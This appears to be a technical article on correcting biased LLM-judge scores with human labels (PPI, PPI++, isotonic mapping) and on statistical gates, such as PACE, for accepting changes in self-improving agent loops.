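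Tuned PPI (PPI++) is simpler than the efficient estimator and has the same large-sample variance whenever both the judge and the raters give pass-or-fail scores. The judge then has only two verdicts, so a straight line can exactly match the raters' pass rate for each one. The line's slope here is 0.77 − 0.20 = 0.57, which is also the optimal $\lambda$ when the judge's average covers all the outputs. The intercept cancels because it appears in both the judge's average and the correction.

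A paired gain takes three main values, so this proof doesn't cover it directly. Little is lost in the running example, though, because the raters' average difference is almost linear in the judge's verdict. The average is −0.53 when the judge prefers the incumbent, −0.01 when it sees no difference and 0.48 when it prefers the candidate.

Tests by Chen and colleagues supported the theory. In simulations of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. For a judge that was correct 60% of the time on both kinds of output, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. Two language models served as judges, and the calibration set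 was a random tenth of the votes, between 40 and 50 per comparison. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that they ruled out almost nothing, and even the PPI++ intervals were too wide to show which model people preferred when the vote was close.

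### Mapping judge scores to human scores

Many judges give grades instead of verdicts. Such a judge can rank outputs correctly even when its grades correspond poorly to the human scale, and a single weight may not fix this. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend converting each judge score into the human score it predicts before applying the correction. The conversion can follow a curve or a straight line. The straight-line version is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

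The usual curve comes from isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher judge score never predicts a lower human score. Among all mappings that respect this rule, it picks the one closest to the labels in squared error. Suppose the judge grades outputs from 1 to 5 and raters mark 200 of them as right or wrong:

| Judge's grade | Outputs labelled | Raters call right | Share right | After isotonic regression |
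|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The shares for grades 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the procedure pools them, which gives both grades a share of 0.30 (24 right out of 80). The other grades' shares don't change. Moving from grade 3 to grade 4 now adds 30 points and moving from 2 to 3 adds nothing, whereas the judge's scale treats the two steps as equal.

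Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, isotonic regression gives the smallest variance of any mapping that never reverses the judge's order. How much this helps depends on how curved the relationship between judge and human scores is. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with three grades, all the corrected estimators did equally well when the human scores rose in equal steps. As the top grade moved further from that straight line, the flexible mappings began to outperform PPI++, but all the corrected intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should.

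A mapping fitted to the labels still needs a correction for its own errors:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(s_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\left(h_i-f^{(-i)}(s_i)\right)$$

$s_i$ is the judge's score for output $i$, $h_i$ is now the human score for that single output, and $f$ is the mapping. $f^{(-i)}$ is the same kind of mapping, fitted without the fold that contains output $i$, which is usually a fifth or a tenth of the labels. The developer can compute this for each version and subtract the results.

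Leaving out the output's own label is essential because isotonic regression preserves the average of the labels it was fitted to. In the table, the mapped scores and the human scores both average 0.49. The remaining discrepancy is always exactly zero when measured on those same labels, so the correction would do nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges against workers' own ratings, warns that skipping this step overstates the method's precision. It also found that predicting the same average rating for every item, without using the judge, brings the overall error close to zero. Mapped scores that match the human average therefore don't show that the judge is useful.

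### Corrections that depend on length and other features

The judge's error may depend on more than its score. If the judge favours long answers, a grade of 4 for a long answer may predict a lower human score than a 4 for a short one. A mapping can account for this by taking length as a second input.

With a random calibration set, plain PPI already removes length bias from the average, so the extra input mainly improves precision. Suppose the judge overstates the candidate's gain by 7 points on tasks where the candidate's answer is longer and by 1 point on the rest, and each kind makes up half of the 2,000 tasks, so the overall bias is 4 points. A random calibration set might contain 120 tasks of the first kind and 80 of the second, and the plain average would put the bias at 4.6 points. Estimating the two discrepancies separately and weighting each by its share of the whole pool brings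 the estimate back to 4.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) takes this much further with CallM, a method that combines the judge's confidence that one of two answers is better with a numerical representation of both texts, then searches for groups of comparisons in which the confidence is systematically too high or too low. On five sets of preference data, CallM reduced the worst error linked to an answer's position by a median of 64%, to its length by 60% and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The best results among the other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Agreement with the human choice rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Explicitly naming the suspect features cut the length error by about another third.

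Length control, one of the competing methods, predicts which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. If human raters prefer longer answers, length control removes that preference, while a mapping fitted to their scores keeps it. The mapping therefore suits a developer who wants to match the raters' scores. A developer who thinks the raters overvalue length should change the rubric.

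CallM's largest gains came from datasets with tens of thousands of human preferences. On the two smallest, with about 700 and 3,000 comparisons, simpler methods sometimes matched or beat it. The experiments tested predictions for single comparisons and did not estimate the gain between two versions of a system. With 200 labels, the data can probably support only one or two features, chosen in advance.

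### A test with five versions

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports the largest test of score mapping for comparing systems. Five versions of a system answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version built to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score, took the place of human raters. GPT-5 scored every answer so that the true averages would be known.

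Each run used between 5% and 100% of GPT-5's scores to map the judge's scores onto GPT-5's scale. Without the mapping, the 95% intervals missed the true average in all 50 repeated runs. They were centred on the wrong number, and they were narrow because the judge had scored so many answers. With the mapping, a correction for its errors and an allowance for its uncertainty, the intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time. The typical error in a version's score fell by roughly 70%, from 0.083 to between 0.022 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

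The coverage figure leaves out the unhelpful version, where the mapping learned on the baseline did not hold. GPT-5 also stood in for the human raters, so the test shows only that a cheap model's scores can recover an expensive model's average. Human scores are noisier and may differ from the judge's in ways that another language model's do not. The five versions were also fixed in advance, so no proposer was searching for answers that the judge overrates.

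Correction did much less for the ranking. The raw scores already put 90.9% of pairs of versions in the right order. Mapping the score alone raised this to 91.8%, and adding answer length raised it to 94.4%. Four of the ten pairs involved the deliberately bad version, which should be easy to place, so these percentages overstate how well each method ranks the other versions.

In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared the mapping with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 preference pairs, where J averaged about 0.41. Both gave intervals with close to the intended coverage, but the mapping's were nine times narrower. Rogan–Gladen's intervals are wider partly because it divides by J and partly because it must convert a graded confidence into a yes or no, which discards information.

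Rogan–Gladen was more accurate than the mapping when the calibration set had a different mix of outcomes from the data being scored. In that data, people preferred the first answer about 51% of the time. When Landesberg and Narayan used calibration sets with a share of 30% or 70%, the mapping's estimates were off by 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. Rogan–Gladen uses a separate judge error rate for each kind of outcome, and the mix doesn't affect these rates as long as the judge treats each kind the same way in both sets.

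### Choosing an estimator

The effect on rankings is small because adding the same constant to every version's score changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. A correction affects a comparison only if it differs between the versions. In the running example it differs by 4 points, because the judge is that much more lenient with the candidate than with the incumbent.

Divekar used 100 human labels to correct the scores from 8,400 AI judgments and rank three variants of a live search system. A later test on real customers confirmed the order. The judge alone could not separate the variants. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that inflated all three similarly, but an equal shift would have left the gaps between them intact, so the judge must also have compressed the differences or favoured some variants over others.

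Applying the same mapping to both versions can still change their order, because it shifts different scores by different amounts. Suppose one version gets a 3 on every task, while another gets a 1 on half of them and a 4 on the rest. The judge's averages are 3 and 2.5, but the human scores predicted from the isotonic table above average 0.30 and 0.35, so the second version ranks higher after the correction.

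For pass-or-fail scores and a random calibration set covering both versions, PPI++ is the sensible default. Other conditions favour other methods:

| Situation | Estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen labels or fewer, and a judge that may be close to guessing | Human labels alone | Wide intervals |
| Random labels and a judge known to be accurate on the raters' own scale | Plain PPI | More variance than the labels alone if the judge is worse than expected |
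| Random labels, pass-or-fail scores, judge of unknown quality | PPI++ with cross-fitting | A poorly estimated weight when labels are few |
| Random labels and graded scores that relate to human scores along a curve | Isotonic mapping plus a cross-fitted correction | False precision if the same labels fit and check the mapping |
| Many labels, and errors that vary with a known feature such as length | Mapping that includes the feature | Overfitting when groups are small |
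| Labels with a different mix of right and wrong outputs, and error rates known to be the same in both sets | Rogan–Gladen | Large errors when Youden's J is small or the rates differ |

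## Measuring the uncertainty that remains after correction

The corrected gain of 2 points comes from one sample of 200 labelled tasks. Before using this figure in a gate, the developer has to estimate how much it would vary across other samples.

### Two sources of error

Suppose for now that the labelled tasks are a separate random draw, so that the judge's average difference and the average discrepancy subtracted from it are independent. The variance of their difference is then the sum of their variances, and each average has the variance of a single item divided by the number of items:

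$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta})=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the judge's paired differences over $N$ judged tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$, the residual variance, is the variance of the discrepancy over $n$ labelled tasks. Chen and colleagues derive the same two-part formula for a single version's average.

The judge preferred one version on 500 of the 2,000 tasks, with an average difference of 0.06, so $\sigma_g^2$ = 500/2,000 − 0.06² = 0.2464. On the labelled tasks it overstated the gain 24 times and understated it 16 times, so $\sigma_w^2$ = 40/200 − 0.04² = 0.1984. This gives

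$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta})=\frac{0.2464}{2{,}000}+\frac{0.1984}{200}=0.000123+0.000992=0.001115$$

and a standard error of 3.3 points. The small number of labels accounts for 89% of the variance.

Judging ten times as many tasks would lower the standard error only to 3.2 points, and no amount of judging could bring it below 3.1. Labelling another 200 tasks would lower it to 2.5.

The residual variance depends on all the judge's mistakes, including those that cancel out in the bias. A judge that overstated the gain on 8 of the 200 tasks and never understated it would have the same 4-point bias but a standard error of 1.8 points. If a judge with a graded scale overstated every gain by the same amount, the residual variance would be zero and one label would be enough to correct the bias.

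Landesberg and Narayan found a similar imbalance in their test with five versions of a system. When they used GPT-5's scores for 50 of 1,000 answers, uncertainty about the mapping from judge scores to GPT-5 scores made up about 90% of the total variance. Elsewhere they say only that the share is over 50% with 5% of answers labelled. They fitted a curve instead of subtracting an average, so it is partly a coincidence that their figure is close to 89%.

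In the running example, the 200 labelled tasks are among the 2,000, so the two averages are not independent and the exact variance has a third term, $-2\,\text{Cov}(g,w)/N$. The covariance is positive, about 0.123, because the judge tends to overstate the gain on tasks where it prefers the candidate. A sample with more of these tasks raises both averages, so part of the error cancels in the subtraction. This lowers the standard error from 3.3 to 3.2 points.

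### What happens to the lower bound

A gate needs a lower confidence bound on the gain. With a normal approximation, the one-sided 95% bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the bounds would fall below the true gain.

| Method | Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 6 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
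| Plain correction, labels from separate tasks | 2 | 3.3 | −3.5 |
| Plain correction, labels among the 2,000 | 2 | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| Human labels alone | 2 | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| PPI++ | 2 | 2.7 | −2.4 |

The standard error behind the uncorrected bound of 4.2 covers only the random choice of tasks, so the bound can make the evidence for the candidate look stronger than it is. High agreement between the judge and the raters doesn't prevent this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no real difference, in which a sound test would find one 5% of the time. In one case with pass-or-fail scores, the judge had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", yet tests on its raw scores found a difference about 37% of the time. With graded scores, false positives were most common at agreement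 levels between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. After correction, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% for all nine tests that Arawjo adapted.

As the previous section showed, the plain correction is no more precise here than the human labels alone, whose variance is 40/200 − 0.02² = 0.1996 per task. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that labels alone do better than plain PPI when the model's predictions are too poor or there are too few unlabelled items. Here the judge's predictions are too poor, since even unlimited judging would not reduce the standard error.

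Arawjo expresses the benefit of PPI++ as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters'. In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.31, so 200 labels do the work of nearly 280. Arawjo recommends a judge with a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which multiplied the value of the labels by about 1.5 in simulations, and advises against using one below 0.2.

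For a gate, $\rho$ has to be the correlation between the judge's score difference between two versions and the raters' score difference between them. A judge that can tell easy tasks from hard ones may agree well with raters on single outputs, because both versions pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. It can still be poor at telling which version did better. A correlation measured on single outputs can therefore make the judge look much more useful for the gate than it is.

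### How many labels a gate needs

The same variances show, before anyone labels anything, how small a gain the gate could detect. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance that the lower bound is above zero when the true gain is $\Delta$. With human labels alone, the number of labelled tasks is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma_h^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the raters' differences. The 1.645 limits false gains to 5%, and the 0.842 provides the 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a gain of 2 points, this comes to 6.18 × 0.1996/0.02², or about 3,100 tasks.

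A judge reduces this number only up to a limit. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study that needs $n^*$ human ratings without a judge still needs at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ with one, however many judge scores it adds. In the running example, that minimum is about 2,100 labels, and the requirement is about 2,350 if the judge scores 10,000 tasks. A better judge saves more labels. In Kim's example, where the judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.70, a study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge needs 65 if the judge scores 2,000 items, and never fewer than 60.

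This table shows the smallest true gain, in percentage points, that the example's gate would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Labelled tasks | Labels alone | PPI++, 2,000 judged tasks | PPI++, unlimited judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

With 200 labels, the gate will usually reject a candidate that is really 2 points better. Even if people labelled all 2,000 tasks, it would often miss a gain of that size. The developer would have to find more tasks or settle for detecting only larger gains.

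If the two versions worked on different tasks, each were right about 60% of the time, and raters scored 200 outputs from each, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points instead of 3.2. Landesberg and Narayan's planning formula assumes two independent estimates, so it can overestimate how many labels a paired comparison needs.

Narrow changes are easier to verify than broad ones. In the example, raters see a difference between the versions on 20% of tasks. If a candidate changed the result on only 5% of tasks but still gained 2 points overall, about 770 labels would be enough to verify the gain without a judge, because fewer wins and losses would cancel out.

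An experiment by Landesberg and Narayan shows how slowly the error falls as labels are added. GPT-4o mini predicted whether 974 code samples would pass their unit tests, and the test results served as the labels. The typical error in a version's average score was 0.048 with raw predictions, 0.039 after a correction based on 49 labels, 0.019 with 244 labels and 0.008 with all 974. Twenty times as many labels cut the error to about a fifth, which is close to what the square-root relationship in the formulas predicts. These figures exclude two versions for which the correction failed.

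To plan this way, the developer needs a value for $\rho^2$, which usually comes from a pilot, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. With 30 labels, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.77. Detecting a 2-point gain could then require a minimum of anywhere from about 1,300 to 2,900 labels. A developer who plans for only 1,300 may collect them all and still have a lower bound on the gain that is below zero.

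If the judge is known to be more reliable on some kinds of task than on others, raters can concentrate on those where it is weak. In Kim's calculations, this saved up to 12.9% of the labels when $\rho^2$ was 0.8 for one group of items and 0.1 for the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%, which is hardly worth the extra bookkeeping.

### Dividing the budget between judging and labelling

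Landesberg and Narayan derive the best split of a fixed budget from the two-part variance formula. Let $c_J$ be the cost of one more judged task and $c_H$ the cost of one more labelled task. An extra dollar spent on labels reduces the variance by about $\sigma_w^2/(n^2c_H)$, and an extra dollar spent on judging reduces it by about $\sigma_g^2/(N^2c_J)$. At the best split the two are equal, so

$$\frac{n}{N}=\sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_g^2}}$$

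They call this the square-root law. If a labelled task costs 100 times as much as a judged one, the best ratio for the plain correction in the example is $\sqrt{0.01\times 0.1984/0.2464}$, or 9%. The example already uses 10%, so splitting the same budget differently wouldn't make the 2-point gain detectable. Halving the standard error would take four times the budget.

Under the law, labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending at the best split, which gives a quick check. Here labels account for 91% of the spending and 89% of the variance. If their share of the variance is much higher than their share of the spending, the developer should buy more labels.

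Landesberg and Narayan's test failed this check. GPT-5's labels cost about 16 times as much as the judge's scores, and with 5% of answers labelled, those labels caused about 90% of the variance. Under the law, the recommended share is about 17%. Landesberg and Narayan kept to 5% to save money, and that was enough to rank most of the versions correctly.

PPI++ relies less on the judge, so the best ratio of human-labeled to judged tasks in the example rises from 9% to about 15%. But moving to that ratio, by labeling 206 tasks and judging about 1,390 for the same money, would lower the standard error by less than 1%.

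The cost of a judged task should include running both versions on it. This expense may be negligible for a chatbot, but a coding agent can work on a task for hours. If running and judging a task costs as much as labelling it, the best share of tasks to label under the law is about 90%, and using the judge saves very little.

### Small calibration sets

The normal approximation works reasonably well with 200 labels but less well with 20. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many samples with replacement from the data, recalculates the estimate for each and uses the spread of those estimates to set the interval. Arawjo advises against it for fewer than 100 items. In simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case, and with paired pass-or-fail scores no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. In a test on real data, a small model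 sorted support tickets using eight prompts. With 20 tickets, 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true value 88% of the time with the simplest method and 82% with a more elaborate one.

Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired pass-or-fail scores. It adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss before applying the normal formula. With 20 labels, this keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when there are few wins and losses, but it changes almost nothing with 200.

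Landesberg and Narayan, by contrast, recommend the bootstrap because their correction fits a curve to the labels, and the curve itself is uncertain. Intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true average only 15 to 52% of the time. Leaving out one part of the labels at a time to estimate the curve's uncertainty raised coverage to between 70 and 89%. A bootstrap that refitted the curve in every resample, together with a correction for the curve's errors, reached 93 to 99%. They used graded scores and at least 250 judged answers, so this doesn't contradict Arawjo's warning about small pass-or-fail sets. Developers who fit a curve, rather than only subtracting an average, should refit it in every resample.

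Even a cross-fitted correction can give intervals that are slightly too narrow at the size of the running example. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations with a sample size of 2,000 in which cross-fitted 95% intervals had slightly less than 95% coverage when a tenth of the items were labelled. Coverage was close to 95% when a fifth or more were labelled. The 95% level is therefore approximate for a gate that uses 200 labels out of 2,000.

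A small calibration set may also contain no disagreements between the judge and the raters. If they agree on all tasks in a set of 30, the estimated residual variance is zero, so the formula treats the judge as perfect and the standard error falls to 1.1 points, the same as for the uncorrected score. But a judge that misstates the gain on 9% of tasks would still show no disagreements in 30 tasks about 6% of the time. If all its mistakes favoured the candidate, the bias would be 9 points, more than the whole apparent gain.

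As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items on which the judge makes the smallest possible mistake, one in each direction, and disclosing this in the results. For paired differences, these could be one task where the judge overstates the gain by one pass and another where it understates the gain by one pass. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the standard error from the labels rises from zero to 4.4 points. The next section covers bounds that assume only that scores have a known minimum and maximum.

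Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics below 15 labels per version, and the paper recommends at least 30. These minimums are meant to keep the calculations trustworthy, but they don't ensure a useful answer. With 30 labels and PPI++, a gain would have to be about 17 points or more for the example's gate to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### When the system's own results vary

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured this by comparing runs of an unchanged agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The outcome differed on about 8% of the tasks. Three changes to the agent's instructions altered the outcome on a further 17%, so about a third of the differences a developer would have seen were noise.

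If each version runs once per task, the variance formula already includes this noise, because it makes the paired differences vary more from task to task. With $k$ runs per version on each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variance of the true difference across tasks and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the run-to-run variance of a single paired difference. Repeating runs reduces only the run-to-run part, while adding tasks reduces both. A fixed number of labels therefore goes further on new tasks than on repeats, unless the developer has no more tasks.

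Repeated runs of one task, like tasks from one user session, are not independent. Wang and Qi compared a language-model judge with a trusted check on 80 runs, four on each of 20 tasks. The judge's agreement with the check was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always giving the same verdict. All 4 of its wrong approvals came from one task, and all 8 of its wrong rejections came from two others. When they resampled whole tasks, the 95% interval for agreement ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

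Wang and Qi also tested whether weaker judges select worse changes. In their results, weaker judges tended to do so, but the trend was small enough to be chance. They estimate that settling the question would take about 220 tasks instead of 20.

### Tracking bias and spread in a running loop

A loop can monitor the bias and the spread of its errors separately as it runs. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, built such a loop, in which a program forecasts how well a proposed change to an agent will do before the agent is tested. The loop subtracts the program's average past error from the forecast, and if the result is below the score of the version being modified, it requests one revision of the change. It then tests the new agent regardless of the forecast.

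The average error starts at zero, and the loop re-estimates it before each decision from the current program's past forecasts. Every five rounds, the agent also proposes a new version of the forecasting program. The loop compares the old and new programs on the next five changes. For each program it calculates the forecast errors $e_j$, their average $b$, and the centred mean squared error:

$$\text{CMSE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j-b)^2$$

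where $K$ is 5. The ordinary mean squared error equals $b^2$ plus the CMSE, so the CMSE is the part that subtracting the average error leaves behind. It plays the same role as residual variance does for a judge. The new program replaces the old one only if its task-by-task forecasts improve and its CMSE does not increase.

Suppose one program's errors are 8, 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, and another's are −8, 7, −5, 6 and 0. Without correction, the first is less accurate, with an average error of 10 and a mean squared error of 102, compared with 0 and 34.8 for the second. Subtracting each program's average error leaves the first with a CMSE of 2 and the second with 34.8, so the first program, whose bias is large but steady, is the better choice for a loop that corrects it. The same reasoning applies to choosing a judge.

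Xie and colleagues correct forecasts using observed results, such as whether code passed its tests, rather than correcting a judge's scores with human labels. They test every change, so they don't have to estimate bias from a small labelled sample of the outputs. Their agents improved faster than agents in a loop without forecasts, but no comparison removed only the bias correction, so its contribution is unknown.

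The loop also triggers revisions without accounting for the remaining uncertainty. It compares the corrected forecast with the earlier version's score, with no standard error or margin. In the coding experiments, both figures covered only ten tasks, so a single task could change the observed score by 10 points. At worst, a mistake at this stage leads to an unnecessary revision or a missed one. But a gate that compared a corrected gain with zero in the same way would install the running example's candidate, whose estimated gain is 2 points with a standard error of about 3 points.

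## Deciding whether to accept one candidate

Rules for accepting or rejecting a candidate differ in how much evidence they require and in whether they test the judge's scores or the scores humans would give.

### From any rise in score to a margin

The loosest rule keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. This rule works better when candidates are scored on tasks the proposer hasn't seen. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) built an agent that rewrites its own strategy, skills and playbook, and keeps the new text only if it does no worse on held-out tasks. Without this check, the agent got a perfect score on the tasks it had learned from and scored 33 points lower on the test.

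*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other loops that add further conditions. Self-Harness requires a higher score on at least one of two task sets and no decline on either. HarnessX checks for new failures on tasks that the agent used to solve. MOSS asks the user for approval and can restore the old version.

Simply comparing scores doesn't account for chance. Suppose a useless change alters the results on 10 of 40 tasks, with each altered result equally likely to be a win or a loss. The candidate will score higher than the incumbent about 38% of the time.

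A paired significance test is stricter. It uses only the discordant pairs, the tasks that exactly one of the two versions passes, and computes the probability that a change with no effect would win at least as many of them as the candidate did. That probability is 38% for 6 wins and 4 losses, and 1% for 9 wins and 1 loss. The gate accepts the candidate if the probability is below a preset level, usually 5%.

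Requiring the lower confidence bound on the gain to be above zero is nearly equivalent, but the bound can include the correction for the judge's bias and also shows how large the gain is likely to be. With enough tasks, a gain of 0.2 points can be clearly above zero and still be too small to justify installing a new version. A stricter gate therefore requires the bound to exceed a margin, the smallest gain worth accepting.

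The strictest gates also protect abilities that the candidate was not meant to change. In the gate that Lonkar proposes, a candidate has to satisfy

$$L_{\text{main}}\ge\delta\quad\text{and}\quad L_k\ge-\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every protected ability } k$$

where $L$ is a lower confidence bound on the change in an ability, $\delta$ is the margin and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest tolerated loss. (With several main objectives, passing on one is enough.) The gate measures the main gain against the incumbent, but it measures protected abilities against a fixed earlier version, so that a series of small losses can't add up unnoticed. Some requirements, such as limits on which tools and data the system may use, are outside this arithmetic. A candidate that breaks one of them fails, however high its score.

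Checking that a candidate hasn't lost an existing ability also requires human labels. Suppose humans label 200 tasks for that ability and the standard error is 3.2 points, as for the human labels in the running example. A candidate that leaves the ability unchanged then has an 80% chance of passing only if the tolerated loss is about 8 points. If five abilities are tested this way and the results are independent, the candidate would pass all five tests only a third of the time.

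### Accepted, rejected or inconclusive

Lonkar distinguishes three outcomes. The gate accepts a candidate that meets every condition, and rejects one that breaks a fixed requirement or that the evidence shows falls short. If the lower bound is too low but the data don't show that the candidate falls short, the result is inconclusive, because the candidate may still be good enough.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that improved an image classifier by training copies of it further, then comparing the best copy (the candidate) with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of labelled images. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the parent on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. In the next round the counts were 401 and 405, so the gate kept the parent, even though the new candidate had looked 0.4 points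 better during development. The two later scored within 0.04 points of each other on a separate set of images.

Whether that second result is a rejection or inconclusive depends on the margin. The standard error was about 0.11 points, so the upper 95% bound on the gain was about 0.2 points. If any gain above zero is worth having, the test was inconclusive. If the margin is 1 point, the upper bound is below it, and the gate can reject the candidate. In the running example, the PPI++ estimate of 2 points has a lower bound of −2.4 and an upper bound of 6.4, so the result is inconclusive with either margin.

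The incumbent stays whether the candidate is rejected or the result is inconclusive, because replacing it requires evidence that the candidate is better. The two outcomes belong in separate log entries because they call for different responses. The developer has little reason to return to a rejected candidate. An inconclusive one may deserve more labels, or the developer could test it together with other promising changes, since a larger total gain is easier to detect. The log also helps to explain why a loop has stopped improving. Cai and colleagues suggest comparing such records with extra measurements of the proposer's output, to find out whether the proposer rarely writes good changes or the gate has too little evidence to accept them.

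Adding labels until the bound rises above zero can mislead, though, because each new batch is another chance for the bound to cross zero by luck. Lonkar allows additional sampling only if the developer planned it in advance or uses a test that stays valid no matter how often the developer checks the results.

### PACE: a test that can stop at any time

PACE is a test of this kind. It treats the comparison as a series of bets that the candidate will win the next discordant pair, and it works as follows:

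1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run both versions on a task and skip it if both pass or both fail.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if it loses.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
5. Keep the incumbent if the tasks run out first.

These multipliers come from betting half the current wealth each time. In general, with a bet of $\lambda$ the wealth $E$ changes by

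$$E\leftarrow E\,(1+\lambda)\ \text{after a win},\qquad E\leftarrow E\,(1-\lambda)\ \text{after a loss}$$

The wealth starts at 1, rises to 1.5 after one win and 2.25 after a second, then falls to 1.125 after a loss. Eight straight wins from the start would raise it to 25.6, which is enough to accept the candidate.

The threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the accepted error rate of 5%. If a change is useless, each bet is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. The wealth can then reach 20 at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, someone who stopped betting at 20 would have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the developer checks the wealth and whenever the test stops.

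ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, another language model proposed one change to the solver's instructions, and the gate had 40 problems to assess it with. ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction so that removing it would be a real improvement. Another 120 problems, hidden from the gate, were used to check which accepted changes had helped.

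Over five random seeds, the simple rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 42% of them brought no improvement on the hidden problems. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it accepted an average of 3.0, and 30% brought no improvement. PACE accepted one change per run, and it was the real improvement every time. With the smaller model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the larger one, the average gain was 74 points under PACE and 54 under the simple rule, whose results varied widely between seeds. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

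PACE accepted only five changes per model, so even with no errors among them, the true error rate could be as high as 45%. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, which suggests that testing paired results mattered more than betting on them. PACE was also slower to accept smaller gains. When the planted instruction did less damage, and removing it could gain only about 18 points, the simple rule gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

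In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied from run to run. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of which did not help on the hidden problems, while PACE accepted fewer than one.

### Why the size of the bet matters

Betting half the wealth is too aggressive for a modest advantage. If the candidate wins a share $q$ of the discordant pairs, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

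$$q\ln 1.5+(1-q)\ln 0.5$$

per pair. This is positive only if $q$ is above 63%. By the judge's verdicts, the example's candidate wins 310 of 500 discordant pairs, or 62%, so the wealth tends to shrink. After all 500 pairs it would be about 0.0025.

The candidate could still pass, because PACE stops the first time the wealth reaches 20, which happens in about two-thirds of random task orders. The decision would therefore depend on the order of the tasks, even though the judge's preference is very clear. A useless change, with an even chance of winning each contest, would win 310 or more of 500 less than once in a million tries. With only 40 tasks, as in ZayxShawn's experiments, a candidate with the same advantage would pass a few per cent of the time.

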